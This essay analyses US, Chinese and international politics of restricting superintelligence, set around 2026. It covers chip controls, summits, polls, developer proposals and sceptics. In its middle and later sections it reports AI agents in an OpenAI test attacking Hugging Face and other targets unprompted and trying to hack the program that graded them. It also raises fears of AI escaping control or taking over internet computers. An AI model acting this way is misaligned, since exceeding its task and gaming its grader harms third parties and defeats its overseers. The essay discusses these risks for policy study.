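Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he would also let the government block training or releases, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

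David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the many firms making small custom models can't. He also objects that the proposed rules would start at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations of training, about a hundredth of what the leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

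A person could accept everything the advocates say about superintelligence and still agree with Sacks about which companies a law should cover. In October he allowed that some ideas in a bill written by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He had earlier told the companies that they didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). That reply was less convincing, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't, which is why it might want a law.

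The United States has accepted large costs for a different purpose by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, which deprives American companies of customers. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who now works at Anthropic, told senators that the American lead depends on energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. On 19 November a new rule extended the restrictions to data centres outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

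A government afraid of superintelligence might also want to restrict chips, since fewer chips mean fewer places to build it. But it would limit its own projects as well. The American government is instead speeding up its military use of AI. In May it announced agreements with eight leading companies to put their systems on its classified networks, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as establishing the "premier AI-enabled fighting force". Fear of a rival explains these policies much better than fear of superintelligence does.

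### What China's leaders say

Chinese leaders speak more openly about losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping told Trump in September that AI must develop under human control, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

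An essay in *Qiushi* is addressed first to the Party's own officials, so it is better evidence of belief than a speech to foreigners, but it does not bind the government. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could be costly for Chinese companies, but safety rules are different from a limit on how capable AI may become, and China has not proposed to stop short of superintelligence on its own.

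Fear of a rival could also explain China's interest in restraint. A country that is behind in computing power has reason to want limits on the leader, whether or not it expects superintelligence to kill everyone. It is therefore harder to tell whether China fears a rival or the technology itself than it is for the United States, which is ahead and would have to give something up.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote of "super intelligence" and the Chinese of AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said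 they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, the two leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

None of this requires either country to give up a system it would otherwise build. The incident channel could still help, because each side's choice in a trust game depends on what it knows about the other.

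### Declarations by everyone else

Other governments have made stronger statements. The first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration with 28 signatories that focused on safety and fair access. Official concern then faded while AI systems grew more capable. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments were stressing "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reports.

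*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes three days at the UN in September. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme. On Wednesday, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

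Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

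The countries most willing to sign are mostly those least able to build a superintelligence, so they give up little by signing, like the members of the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. They can still be sincere, since a small country would be as exposed to an uncontrolled system as a large one and has no chance of building one first. But the two governments whose restraint matters most have promised each other only talks, a communication channel and some undefined guardrails. Support for such bans can also be conditional. Finland took part in the September declaration only months after it had left the landmine treaty because it decided it needed mines.

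### What the public wants

Americans tell pollsters that they want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security, surveyed about 3,000 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred faster development even if that meant fewer rules. In the same survey, 79 percent considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A president could cite these results to support a pause or to oppose one.

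The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI and published the results in October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would not accept any.

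People may object to AI for reasons other than danger. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that 63 percent of Americans supported banning AI smarter than people, while 69 percent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. Some of the opposition to sentient AI was probably moral, since a machine's feelings don't threaten anyone. But some respondents may have feared a sentient machine because they imagined it would have a will of its own.

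Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came close to comparing the two kinds of argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they used headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. Campaigners can apparently use both arguments without one weakening the other. But the experiments measured worry, not support for a ban, and worry doesn't always lead to political demands, as the surveys about nuclear war showed. Present harms are also only partly a moral matter, since readers might themselves be harmed by a biased algorithm.

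### What the developers want

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a ban. Since then, according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have come to believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

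In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was an incident that summer, when AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that.

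He nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI can be enormously useful, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. His fear of AI leads him to slow down, but his fear of a rival limits how much.

OpenAI's position is conditional in another way. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. To measure progress they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence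 to Keep Humans in Control* that they named no first limit, timetable or means of enforcement. Faisal adds that outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI publishes, because they come from its internal code.

The companies have made some sacrifices. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the start of training its next generation by at least six weeks. But these delays are short, and both companies are still competing. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. This could mean that Anthropic doesn't believe its own warnings, or that it does but expects its rivals to go ahead anyway, since a company in a trust game would behave the same way in either case.

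Some who share Amodei's fear think his plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown at home can't be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China raced anyway, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

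### The doubters

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. People have that wish because they evolved as social animals, he argues, and engineers needn't build it into a machine. He thinks they can give machines goals and guardrails and improve these by trial and error, as they improved jet engines.

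The first argument is now a weaker reason for calm. Unreleased Anthropic models have found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, so language models can evidently do original research, whatever they lack. The argument about domination is stronger, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that it isn't enough. By Amodei's account, the agents were trying to succeed at their task and to hack the program that graded them, which required no wish to dominate anyone. LeCun could fairly reply that this was one company's engineering fault, that it did little damage, and that engineers learn from such faults. That reply is convincing as long as the faults stay small enough to learn from.

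In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it changes the world will depend on people and organisations, which take time to adapt. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

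If they are right, governments can worry about AI and still think a ban is the wrong remedy, because they would have time to notice trouble and respond. The main objection is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that somebody has to adopt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and no hospital or bank had to install them first. More resilient computer networks would also help against that danger, but nobody knows whether they would help enough against a system far more capable than people.

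### How a ban looks to a government that doubts

Suppose one government comes to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and another puts the chance at 1 percent. The second government would think that a treaty stopping everyone at today's level of AI removed hardly any danger but preserved the current ranking of countries. It would then have to explain why the first wants the treaty so badly. It may decide that the first government is sincere but mistaken, and see its campaign as moral proselytism. Or it may decide that the first government is using fear to hide other motives, which foreign critics also suspected behind Britain's campaign against the slave trade.

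Chinese officials would have evidence for the second view. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of restricting computing power partly to researchers who worried about AI safety in general, and argues that the idea became a policy aimed at China in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic, one of the companies that warn most loudly about the danger, also argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't help China catch up. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei's total computing capacity will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep the chip controls, and says that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what the United States would be giving up.

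Americans could be just as suspicious of China. Chinese laboratories are behind but close, so an American pause would give them time to catch up, and China would lose nothing by publishing a warning in *Qiushi* that persuaded the United States to slow down. Sacks sees the same trick within the United States, with rich laboratories warning of danger to hold back start-ups.

Powerful governments that believe in the danger can press a doubter into signing a ban, but the doubter may not keep its word, as Brazil's early promises to end the slave trade show. The believers could show that they are sincere by first accepting limits that hurt themselves. Lifland's pause would do this. So would an offer by the United States to loosen chip controls in exchange for inspection, which would mean giving up part of its lead. But a sacrifice large enough to convince a doubter could also lose the believers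 the race if the doubter remained unconvinced.

### What could spread belief?

Incidents have changed the most minds so far. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that before AI's effects were visible, most policymakers saw it as something like the latest consumer app, and it was hard to persuade them that it needed more than light regulation. After the Hugging Face attack, he called for a slowdown, and the heads of other laboratories agreed within days. Basu presents the White House accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures yet.

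But that response was a voluntary pact. An incident that hurts nobody is easy to treat as a fault to be repaired, and even one that kills may not be enough to change policy, as the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk showed. Radioactive fallout did more, because voters feared for their own children. An incident can also increase fear of a rival rather than of the AI itself.

Part of the problem is that politicians distrust the people reporting the danger. Curi (2026) writes in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials are losing patience with AI leaders and see them as a political liability. In September, AI leaders' warnings met "political intransigence", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A politician who distrusts a company's motives has little reason to accept its description of a danger that only its own engineers have seen.

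Shared testing could provide independent evidence. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, and the companies that signed the White House accord promised something similar. This may help persuade American officials, but it does little to persuade Chinese officials, who can't see the tests and have no reason to trust the testers. A confidential government review persuades nobody outside the government. If American and Chinese scientists repeated the same test and watched the same system escape, neither side would have to rely on the other's account. The new incident channel could at least let the two sides compare accounts of what happened.

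Scientific assessments helped the ozone treaty a great deal, and in that case aircraft could measure the chlorine. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel can examine attacks and failed tests, but it can't measure the chance that a system nobody has built would escape control and kill people. A government that wants to doubt this risk can therefore do so even if it accepts all the panel's findings. The 22 countries adopted their declaration on the day of the panel's warning, and Trump rejected international governance of AI the next day.
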